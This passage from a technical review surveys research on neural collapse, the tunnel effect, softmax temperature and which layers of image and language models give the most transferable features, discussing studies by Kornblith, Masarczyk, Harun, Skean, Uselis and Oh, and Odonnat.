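Three class averages form an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart when measured from its center, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. The averages of $C$ classes arranged this way span only $C-1$ dimensions, just as a triangle fits in a plane. A fully collapsed network with ten classes therefore describes each training image with nine independent numbers, however wide the layer is, and those numbers encode only the class. All its training photographs of jackfruit would have the same representation, so no probe could use it to separate ripe fruit from unripe.

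According to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, inspection of real networks' feature layers does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a point. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also showed with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that collapse on the training images may not carry over to new ones. So a late layer usually retains some variation within each class that a probe can use.

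Researchers also disagree about whether collapse is good for a network. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test images improved as collapse progressed, and they count this among its benefits. Hui and colleagues found several settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse performance, both on new images of the same kind and on other tasks. The result for other tasks is easier to explain, because a new task may depend on the within-class differences that collapse removes.

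Collapse would matter less if it affected only the last representation, since people could take their features from one layer earlier. But Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, found a weaker form of it in a whole run of layers. They compared the variation within classes at layer $\ell$ with the total variation:

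$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^\ell)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^\ell)} < 0.2.$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^\ell)$ is the variance of the representations around their own class averages, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^\ell)$ is their variance around the overall average, both summed over the layer's dimensions. If the total variance is 50 and the within-class variance is 8, the ratio is 0.16 and the layer counts as collapsed. The original definition of collapse requires the within-class variance to vanish.

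Rangamani and colleagues tested fully connected networks, plain convolutional networks and ResNets on four collections of small images. In networks whose final layer collapsed, they found that all the layers from some earlier point onward had collapsed too. From that point on, picking the nearest class average was about as accurate as running the rest of the network. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* extends the finding to networks that predict quantities, so the effect does not depend on class labels. In the collapsed layers of these networks, the features occupy only as many dimensions as the target has.

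### Better classifiers with less transferable features

If collapse makes features less useful for other tasks, training methods that pull examples of the same class closer together should give features that transfer worse. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, which compared nine losses. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each loss, all on the same ImageNet photographs and labels.

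The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for that class slightly below 1. Cosine softmax scores each class only by the angle between the image's representation and the class's weights. Squared error penalises the distance between the scores and fixed target values.

To measure how tightly each network groups its classes, Kornblith and colleagues computed

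$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average between any two images. This class separation is 0 if images of one class are no closer together than other images, and 1 if they all point in the same direction. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer for eight other image collections. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

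| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Cosine softmax was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the standard loss on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). The researchers report similar findings for chest X-rays.

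Pets is the exception, but it supports the same explanation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so a network that groups ImageNet's classes tightly already separates most of the breeds. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that these networks overfit to the training classes rather than the training images.

Because the nine losses differ in many ways, the researchers also ran a test that varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, which sets how sharply the network's probabilities respond to differences between scores. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9 to 77.6 per cent and cut accuracy on Cars from 62.9 to 38.6 per cent. Raising it again to 0.08 cut accuracy on Cars to 25.7 per cent without improving accuracy on ImageNet, which stayed at 77.6.

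The same paper also has some of the clearest evidence for the general-to-specific pattern. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare networks trained on the same photographs and labels with different losses. Most layers were very similar whichever loss was used, and consistent differences appeared only in about the last third, from around block 13 of 16. The drop in transfer accuracy confirms that these differences made the late layers less transferable.

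The choice of loss hardly mattered once the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on the new task: average accuracy over the eight collections ranged only from 85.1 to 86.4 per cent, presumably because fine-tuning changes the late layers substantially anyway. Kornblith and colleagues caution that they studied moderately large networks trained on ImageNet, and that training data with more classes might weaken the trade-off.

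### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network that is large for its task stops building more complex features partway through. Its first layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress that result and pass it on. On the older view, every layer builds more complex features from the previous layer's and so contributes to the answer.

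By definition, the tunnel starts at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7 of 19. In ResNet-34 it was layer 20 of 34, but a 98 per cent threshold would move it to layer 29. The boundary is therefore much less sharp in the ResNet. In a 13-layer fully connected network, the tunnel started at layer 4.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by counting the directions in which a layer's representations had more than a thousandth of the variance of the largest direction. In VGG-19 and the fully connected network, this count, the numerical rank, fell through the tunnel to roughly the number of classes. Meanwhile, each class's cluster tightened and the clusters moved apart, much as in neural collapse. The ranks in ResNet-34 were higher and less regular, with a spike at layer 29.

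The researchers then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the CIFAR-10 networks had not been trained to recognise. Accuracy on these out-of-distribution classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell together with the rank. Accuracy on the original classes did not fall. Testing only the original task would therefore make the tunnel layers look slightly redundant but harmless, even though they remove information needed to reuse the network for other tasks.

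With other datasets, the drop again began near the start of the tunnel. It was smallest for STL-10, which takes its photographs from ImageNet but shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. As with Pets in the experiments on losses, the late layers still worked well on new photographs when the classes were familiar.

Adding layers lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor almost unchanged. The tunnel began at about layer 4 in fully connected networks of various depths, and at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shorter VGG networks from scratch, and these performed about as well as the full network unless they had fewer layers than its extractor. Relative depth is therefore a poor guide to how specific a layer is, since the layer halfway through a network may belong to the extractor if the network is short and to the tunnel if it is longer.

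The number of layers needed to separate the classes depended more on the number of classes than on the number of images. VGG-19 needed 7 layers for CIFAR-10 and also for CINIC-10, which has ten classes too but many more images. It needed 8 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The difference was bigger in ResNet-34, which needed 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 29 for CIFAR-100.

Tunnels resemble the blocks of nearly identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues had found in large ResNets. Those layers also added little to probe accuracy. But when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, the network performed significantly worse, even though training had changed those weights much less than the extractor's. The rank of the deep layers fell within the first few dozen training steps, long before the terminal phase in which Papyan and colleagues had described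 neural collapse. This suggests that the network compresses its late representations almost from the start, and that the extractor then learns to work with the few remaining directions.

### Which networks have tunnels

All these experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most a hundred classes. Harun and colleagues asked whether the effect held under more realistic conditions. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, 52 on ImageNet-100, which contains a hundred of ImageNet's classes, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained 8,604 linear probes, covering every layer of every network, on the original task and on eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft.

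They also changed the definition of a tunnel. Accuracy on the original task can be a poor guide to when transferability starts to fall. In one VGG network, the probe for the original task reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on other data had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues therefore used the other data directly. If $a_m$ is the accuracy of the best layer on a new task and $a_p$ that of the second-to-last layer, the network retains

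$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

per cent of its performance. If the best layer reaches 60 per cent accuracy and the second-to-last layer 45, then $r$ is 75. The researchers call a tunnel strong if $r$ is below 80, medium from 80 to 90, weak from 90 to 95 and negligible above that.

By this measure, averaged over the eight collections, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had negligible ones. Harun and colleagues conclude that the tunnel effect is not universal. Most networks in their sample still had tunnels, but they had deliberately included conditions that produce them, such as tiny images and training without augmentation, so these counts do not show how common tunnels are in the networks people use in practice.

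The paired comparisons say more, because they show what made the difference.

| Change to the network or its training | Retained before (%) | Retained after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training with random crops and mirror images | 64 | 78 |
| Going from 11 to 17 layers in a VGG network | 89 | 69 |
| Removing the pooling steps from the first two stages of VGG networks | 65 | 84 |
| Switching from VGG-17, with 3 by 3 filters in its first layer, to ResNet-18, with 7 by 7 filters | 77 | 67 |

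Cropping and mirroring, a form of data augmentation, show the network many versions of each photograph. Early pooling shrinks the feature maps before the network has processed them much, which is especially harmful when the image is only 32 pixels on each side. The comparison of first-layer filters is weaker evidence, because VGG-17 and ResNet-18 differ in much more than filter size. The comparison between VGG-11 and ResNet-34, which retained 87 and 63 per cent respectively, has the same weakness. Harun and colleagues attribute that gap to ResNet-34's higher number of weights per training image.

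To test the effect of the number of classes, they kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700, with 100 classes throughout, had a fairly small effect. Neural collapse may explain this, since a fully collapsed network needs only nine dimensions for ten classes but 99 for a hundred. A network that keeps more distinctions for its own task is more likely to keep some that another task can use.

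Higher resolution also helped. In a 17-layer VGG network, the tunnel ran from layer 9 to layer 16 with 32-by-32-pixel images, but started only at layer 13 with 224-by-224 images. On average, though, resolution had a small effect on the percentage retained, and going from 32 to 64 pixels had almost none. The benefit was much larger on another of the researchers' measures, the product of a network's accuracy on its own task and its accuracy on the new one, after subtracting chance from both.

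The two measures can disagree because the percentage retained does not measure how good the features are. Suppose one network reaches 40 per cent on a new task at both its best and its second-to-last layer, while another reaches 70 per cent at its best layer and 60 per cent at its second-to-last. The first network retains 100 per cent and has no tunnel, and the second retains 86 per cent, but the second is the better source of features.

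Harun and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that used eight properties of the networks and their training to predict the percentage retained, and it explained 62 per cent of the variation. The number of classes had the largest positive influence, followed by augmentation. Whether a network used convolution or attention had the least influence. This counts against the idea that vision transformers have more general late layers because of their design, and suggests that their training data and methods matter more.

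The researchers also tested two ResNet-50s, four vision transformers and two ConvNeXts, all widely used networks trained on the full thousand-class ImageNet. Only the ResNet-50s had tunnels, and those were weak. So strong tunnels seem to occur mainly in networks trained on few classes, or on small images with little augmentation.

Harun and colleagues revised the hypothesis based on these results. In a network of $N$ layers, the extractor is the first $K$ layers, and $K$ grows with the diversity of the training data until, with enough diversity, $K = N$ and the tunnel disappears. The experiments support the direction of this relationship but don't establish their claim that $K$ is proportional to diversity, because "diversity" combines classes, crops and resolution without a common unit. The revised hypothesis also leaves out the design choices, such as depth and early pooling, that made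 large differences in their comparisons.

Generalization does not always rise once and then fall once with depth. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) assess how well each layer represents a set of related classes, including any the network has not trained on. They found that generalization to unseen classes does not change steadily with depth, and that a network's classification accuracy predicts it poorly. In the earlier tunnel experiments, ResNet-34's accuracy on other data recovered briefly at layer 29, the same layer as the spike in rank. The rank spike vanished when Masarczyk and colleagues removed the network's shortcut connections.

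Even when a network has no tunnel for new classes, an earlier layer may work better than the last on other kinds of new data. Classifiers often rely on accidental regularities in their training images, such as grass behind cows, and fail when these change. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* reports that in such cases intermediate layers often generalise much better than the second-to-last layer.

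### Swapping tunnels between tasks

If late layers are specific to their task, replacing them with the late layers from another task should ruin the network's performance. Masarczyk and colleagues tried this and found almost no effect, but Harun and colleagues found a large effect when they repeated the experiment with other data.

Both groups studied continual learning, in which a network learns one task and then trains on another, usually forgetting much of the first. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five of CIFAR-10's classes and then on the other five. They saved the extractor and tunnel after each task, along with a separate output layer for each task, and then combined the parts. Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100. The table gives percentage accuracy on the task the extractor had just learned.

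| Extractor and tunnel | VGG-19, 5 classes per task | ResNet-18, 50 classes, 32 pixels | ResNet-18, 50 classes, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from task 1 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 74.4 |
| Extractor from task 1, tunnel from task 2 | 92.5 | 37.6 | 54.3 |
| Both from task 2 | 93.9 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| Extractor from task 2, tunnel from task 1 | 93.7 | 23.8 | 46.1 |

The two groups also disagreed about whether the tunnel helps a network recover a forgotten task. After VGG-19 had learned task 2, its accuracy on task 1 was only 50.8 per cent. Masarczyk and colleagues retrained an output layer for task 1 on top of the new extractor and the old tunnel, which raised accuracy to 56.1 per cent. Attaching the output layer directly to the extractor, without a tunnel, raised it to 74.4 per cent. In the ResNet with 32-pixel images, accuracy after fine-tuning was higher with the old tunnel (51.4 per cent) than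 without it (45.6 per cent). Masarczyk and colleagues therefore regard the tunnel as independent of the task but harmful to recovery, whereas Harun and colleagues regard it as task-specific and useful.

The number of classes may account for part of the conflict. In a further experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues found that a tunnel trained on the task with more classes worked for both tasks, but one trained on the task with fewer classes did badly on the larger task. The ResNet tasks had 50 classes each, so a difference between tasks can't explain those results, but the larger number of classes per task might. The tunnel in that experiment has to preserve fifty clusters from a harder dataset, while the tunnel in the other has to preserve only five well-separated ones.

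It is also doubtful that both groups swapped the same kind of layer. Harun and colleagues had criticised locating tunnels by accuracy on the original task, but they used that method here to keep the experiments comparable. The method marked layers 14 to 17 of the ResNet as the tunnel for small images and layers 15 to 17 for large ones. When a probe reaches 95 per cent of the final accuracy, the later layers must still supply the rest, and on fifty difficult classes they may still be building features.

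The VGG result has its own weakness, which is that swapping the tunnels was probably a mild test. The tunnel for task 2 started from the weights of the tunnel for task 1, and tunnel layers change little during training, so the two were probably very similar. Training the tunnels from different random weights would make the test harder, but the results could then also reflect the broken co-adaptation between layers that Yosinski and colleagues found in 2014.

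If the VGG result holds, a layer's weights and its representation can differ in how task-specific they are. The tunnel's weights would be general, since they serve either set of classes, but the representation they produce is the least useful one for anything else. This can happen if the tunnel merely keeps the directions that vary most and discards the rest, because the extractor determines which directions those are. Babaiee and colleagues' ConvNeXt filters raised a similar problem, since a component that works in any network may not produce a representation that does.

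Many methods for reducing forgetting protect the late layers, on the assumption that the early ones are universal. In the VGG experiment, almost all the forgetting was in the extractor, and restoring the old tunnel recovered none of the lost performance. Masarczyk and colleagues note that earlier work blaming the late layers had used a VGG-13 with a quarter of the usual width, which leaves less spare capacity for a tunnel. They conclude that where forgetting occurs depends on the network and the tasks.

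### Why networks compress

Class count and depth affect how long a tunnel gets, but they don't explain how training produces one. In 2025, some of the same researchers traced a possible cause to the last step of the network. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, studied the softmax, which turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

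The temperature $T$ is normally 1. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the network gives the first class a probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 10, the same scores give only 0.55, and reaching 0.88 takes scores of 20 and 0. A high temperature therefore has the same effect as small initial scores, and in both cases training has to make the scores much larger.

The quickest way to do so is to align the layers so that each one amplifies the direction that the previous layer amplified most. The effect multiplies with depth. If each of eight layers doubles one direction and multiplies another by 1.2, the first grows 256-fold and the second about fourfold. A few directions soon dominate, and the rank of the representations falls. The updates to a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the representations coming into it, so it is hard for the weaker directions to catch up.

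Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training networks at normal and at high temperature. For a ResNet-34 trained on the full ImageNet, the last layer's accuracy on other data was 5 per cent below the best layer's at normal temperature and 23 per cent below it at high temperature. For ImageNet-100, the gap grew from 6 to 52 per cent with the same data and architecture. High temperature can therefore give a network a strong tunnel even with a hundred classes. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found in 2020 that transfer accuracy fell when they raised the temperature of cosine softmax.

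At high temperature, the compression went further than full neural collapse, which leaves 99 dimensions for a hundred classes. The scores of the ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet-100 had a rank of 99 at normal temperature and 42 at high temperature. Such a network can still tell all the classes apart because the softmax exaggerates small differences between scores. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that two dimensions are enough for any number of classes. One can picture the classes as points on a circle, each the furthest out in its own direction.

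The explanation also accounts for a difference between architectures. VGG-19 starts with smaller scores than a ResNet. Its gap on CIFAR-10 was already 64 per cent at normal temperature, and raising the temperature did not widen it. VGG networks, which supplied the clearest examples of tunnels in 2023, may therefore have been unusually prone to them.

Compressed representations, which keep little information beyond the training classes, describe unfamiliar images less well but make them easier to detect. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this with ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100, using a detection method based on neural collapse to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images. The method ranked a random CIFAR-10 image as stranger than a random CIFAR-100 image 62 per cent of the time with the less compressed network and 76 per cent with the more compressed one, where guessing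 would give 50 per cent.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, may matter too. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNet and VGG networks about 3,900 times on three simple image collections. They compared pairs of optimizers that differ in how they apply weight decay, which keeps weights small by shrinking them a little at every step. Adam adds the shrinkage to the error signal before rescaling that signal for each weight. AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks the weights directly instead.

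Adam often produced neural collapse, but AdamW did not. Zhao and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of each optimizer, that AdamW's kind of weight decay prevents the output weights from reaching the symmetric arrangement that full collapse requires. When they mixed the two kinds in varying proportions, more of Adam's kind brought the network closer to collapse, while accuracy on held-out images barely changed. A network's accuracy on its own task may therefore not indicate how far its last layer has collapsed.

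Switching to AdamW would not necessarily preserve the information that other tasks need. Full collapse requires all four properties, and the most important one for transfer is that each class shrinks towards a point. Zhao and colleagues found AdamW runs in which the classes had shrunk at least as much as with Adam, even though the output weights were far from the symmetric arrangement. They measured only the last layer and did not test transfer, so it remains unknown whether the choice of optimizer affects the length of a tunnel.

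## Which layer of a large pretrained model transfers best, 2020 to 2026

In large pretrained models, a linear probe for a new task usually works best on a layer in the middle of the network or near its end. Early layers are rarely the best, though they should be if they held the most universal representations. Researchers have spent several years working out what determines whether the best layer is in the middle or near the end.

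This is consistent with the 2014 experiment, in which the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, because frozen transfer trains several new layers on top, while a probe adds only a linear classifier. Most recent studies use probes because people who use a large model as a source of features depend on a layer's output as it stands.

### The middle layers of language models

In 2020, image GPT (iGPT), the next-pixel predictor in Mahaut and Baroni's comparison, was an early model whose best features lay around mid-depth. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several earlier hints that intermediate layers can outperform the last one, and tests the idea on language models.

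They scored each layer's representations of texts on 32 tasks, including sorting texts into categories, clustering similar ones and ranking candidates by relevance. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next word; BERT, which fills in hidden words; and Mamba, a state-space model that has no attention layers and processes text in order while updating a fixed-size summary.

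In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, showed the same pattern, so attention can't be the cause.

The comparison is biased towards intermediate layers because Skean and colleagues picked the best of them, often from dozens, after seeing the scores, and compared it with the single last layer. Even if all layers were equally good, the highest-scoring of twenty intermediate layers would usually beat the last by chance. Chance might explain a gain of 2 per cent, but is unlikely to explain one of 16 per cent.

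To find out what is special about the middle, the researchers measured how widely a layer spreads out the tokens of a text. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction $i$, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

With four equally important directions, the entropy $S$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one direction has 97 per cent of the total and the other three have 1 per cent each, $S$ falls to about 0.17. In Pythia, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's was in between.

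This need not contradict the tunnel studies, where compression went together with worse transfer. Those studies measured how many directions separate one image from another, while this entropy measures how much the tokens within one text differ. A layer could give all the words of a film review similar vectors, each reflecting the reviewer's opinion, and still keep positive reviews far from negative ones.

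The dip can't fully explain the strong middle layers, since BERT has strong middle layers but no dip. In Pythia, other measures also tracked task scores more closely than entropy did, including how little a representation changes when typing errors are added to the text.

### Does the objective decide?

Skean and colleagues then probed five vision transformers on ImageNet's thousand classes. ViT had learned from labels, BEiT and MAE by filling in hidden patches, and DINOv2 by matching different views of the same image. In these four, accuracy rose towards the last layers. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image's patches one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where its entropy also dipped. The researchers conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or images, and that predicting the next piece of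 the input moves the best layer to the middle.

Image GPT supports this, since it was trained on pictures but behaves like a language model. A plausible reason is that the last layers of such a model have to produce a specific pixel, patch or word, which may leave less capacity to represent the whole image or text.

BERT fits less well, because its best layers for new tasks also come before the last one, even though its objective is the textual counterpart of BEiT's and MAE's. The vision test had a weakness too. It used photographs sorted into ImageNet's classes, which are close to what several of these models saw in training, and ViT usually learns from ImageNet itself or a larger collection that contains it. Such an easy test could hide the loss of information that other tasks need.

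In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh made the test harder by keeping the classes the same but changing the images. One of their nine datasets is Waterbirds. In its training images, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a network that relies on the background misclassifies a duck in a forest. They therefore report accuracy on the group of images where it is lowest.

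They trained a linear classifier on each layer of a frozen ResNet-50, using the same biased images the network had been trained on. On Waterbirds, the second-to-last layer reached 79.4 per cent and the best earlier layer 87.1. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the figures were 56.0 and 82.0.

When Uselis and Oh trained the Waterbirds classifiers on images from the shifted data instead, the second-to-last layer separated the birds almost as well as the layer before it, at 93.9 per cent against 94.0. The later layer therefore still had the information about birds, but a classifier trained on biased images relied more on the background when it used that layer. The researchers also measured how far new images of a group lay from its training images. For rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, this distance grew most in the second-to-last layer.

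Other datasets did show a loss of accessible information. When the classifiers had plenty of shifted images to train on, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the second-to-last by 16.8 points on coloured handwritten digits and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For vision transformers, the gains on these datasets were only 1.1 and 1.3 points, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images the earlier layers were 0.2 points worse. The architectures may not explain this difference, because the researchers used whatever trained networks were publicly available, and small ResNets trained on a few classes are especially prone to tunnels.

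All of these figures depend on choosing the right layer, which Uselis and Oh did using labelled examples of the shifted data. Without such examples, a user would not know which layer to choose, though the third-to-last layer was a fairly safe choice in their experiments.

### Eight measuring points in every block

All of these studies treat a transformer block as one unit and usually use its output, the residual stream. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) looked inside the blocks as well as at their outputs, training more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision models and nine language models.

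If $x$ is the stream entering a block, the block computes

$$r = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{N}_1(x)), \qquad x' = r + W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\mathrm{N}_2(r)).$$

The normalisation steps $\mathrm{N}_1$ and $\mathrm{N}_2$ bring each token's vector to a standard scale. After attention, $W_1$ expands each vector, often to four times its dimension, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original dimension so that the block can add it to the stream. (Many recent models multiply the output of $\sigma$ by another expanded copy of the vector.) The researchers probed the output of each of the eight operations: two normalisations, attention, two additions, $W_1$, $\sigma$ and $W_2$. They represented a whole text or image by averaging over its tokens.

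They tested the language models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Stream, last layer | Stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best point at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
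| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The best depth was about 70 per cent for the Qwen models and close to 50 per cent for the others. But depth mattered little on the residual stream, where moving from the last layer to 60 per cent depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, or about half a point on average. Using the second normalisation at 60 per cent depth raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over the last layer's residual stream.

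Depth still matters at the better measuring point. In all but one model, choosing the best layer of the residual stream improved results at least as much as choosing the best measuring point in the last layer. But comparing only block outputs underestimates what the middle layers offer. Changing the measuring point, with no further training, brought Gemma 3 12B within 0.2 points of EmbeddingGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3 to represent texts.

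Normalisation only rescales what is already in the stream, so the gain must come from making existing information easier for the probe to use. The test procedure may also have contributed. The language probes had 8 to 16 examples per class and trained for at most 100 steps, with a penalty on large weights. This penalty gives features with small values little influence, because the probe would need large weights to use them. For images, Odonnat and colleagues put all features on the same scale before training the probe, and the second normalisation was the best point in only 9 per cent of cases. Part of its advantage in language models may therefore disappear with a different probe.

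The effect of depth on the stream is small on average, but it also varies with the kind of task. At 60 per cent depth, all eight tasks about sentiment or emotion improved, by 2.0 to 8.9 points when averaged over the nine models. The ten tasks that sort news, tweets or encyclopedia entries by topic changed by between −4.7 and +0.6 points. Perhaps the last layers keep information about the topic because it helps to predict the next word, while the writer's opinion matters less for most words. Odonnat and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the pattern suggests that no single layer of a language model is the most general, even across tasks that all classify short texts.

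### Vision models and unfamiliar images

The vision experiments covered 18 image datasets and four model families: ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2. The output of the nonlinear step $\sigma$ was the best place to measure in 65 per cent of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the last layer was the best depth more often than any other. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the DINOv2 model with 307 million parameters.

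| Images | Stream, last layer | Nonlinear step, last layer | Best point at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Aircraft models | 70.3 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Sketches | 73.9 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Quickdraw doodles | 59.6 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

On CIFAR-10 and the sketches, the last layer was as good as any other if the probe used the right point within it. On the doodles and cells, an earlier layer was clearly better. For the cells, which had 1,139 classes, probing the best point was more than twice as accurate as probing the last layer's stream.

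In this model, the output of $\sigma$ has 4,096 numbers and the stream has 1,024, so the probe gets more inputs from $\sigma$. To test whether this explains the gains, Odonnat and colleagues probed the output of $W_1$, which also has 4,096 numbers. It did worse than the stream, and they conclude that length alone can't explain the gains. But this control is weaker than it looks, because $W_1$ computes weighted sums of a vector of 1,024 numbers, so its 4,096 outputs can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. $\sigma$ is nonlinear, so its output doesn't have that limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from extra dimensions and how much from better features.

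Averaging over patches may also have made some last layers look worse than they are. The researchers left out the CLS token, although Raghu and colleagues had found that when a ViT is trained with a CLS token, single patches in its last layer classify images poorly. ViT had the largest gains of the four families.

The gains were larger for datasets on which the models did worse overall, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model with 99 per cent accuracy can gain at most one percentage point. In a more informative experiment, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. The best layer was earlier when the damage was heavier, and lack of room for improvement can't explain that shift.

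Gains were smaller in model families that had processed more image data. Using the best point removed 15.7 per cent of errors for ViT but only 7.6 per cent for DINOv3, which had processed about 16 times as many patches. The training data of a model trained on more images probably included something like the new task. But the families also differ in training objective and design, and the researchers do not claim that the amount of data caused the difference.

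### The same network before and after fine-tuning

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of these differences because it compares the same network before and after fine-tuning. Odonnat and colleagues took a 12-layer ViT trained on 14 million labelled photographs and probed every layer on four datasets: flowers, CIFAR-10, and two damaged versions of CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and probed the layers again.

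Before fine-tuning, the last layers did well on the flower images and on clean CIFAR-10, but on the damaged images accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. After fine-tuning, accuracy kept rising through the last layers on all four datasets.

The peak in the middle came from a mismatch between the network's training task and the probe's task, and training on the new task removed it. The architecture and the test images were the same both times, so neither can explain the peak. Alain and Bengio's curve for ResNet-50 improved at nearly every step towards the output, as one would expect when a network is probed on its own training task. The fine-tuning experiment covers one model and four datasets, and the researchers used accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the images were. But it is the most direct evidence that the best layer depends on both the network and the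 task.

It also explains much of the disagreement about vision models. Skean and colleagues found the last layers best because ImageNet's classes are familiar to these models, and Uselis and Oh found earlier layers better because they had changed the images. Odonnat and colleagues got both results from the same models by changing the dataset. They also note that other researchers found the best features before the last layer in Perception Encoder, which was trained to match images with captions.

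The results for AIM and AIMv2 also seem to conflict. Both models learn by predicting the next piece of an image, but AIM's best layer was in the middle, while AIMv2's was often the last. This is probably because AIMv2 has a separate decoder that makes the predictions, and Odonnat and colleagues probed only the layers before it. The last layer they probed is therefore a middle layer of the full model used in training.

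The size of the gains also depends on the benchmark. The improvements of up to 16 per cent in language models came from a mixture of tasks that included clustering and ranking. Clustering and ranking typically compare representations directly, without a trained classifier that could ignore unhelpful features, so a poorly scaled last layer hurts their results more. With trained classifiers on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, even the best location at any depth gained only 2.0 to 4.1 points.

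### Combining layers

If each task needs a different layer, a probe could use all of them. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Head2Toe* with networks trained on ImageNet. They tested the method on 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each, ranging from identifying pets to estimating distances in computer-generated scenes.

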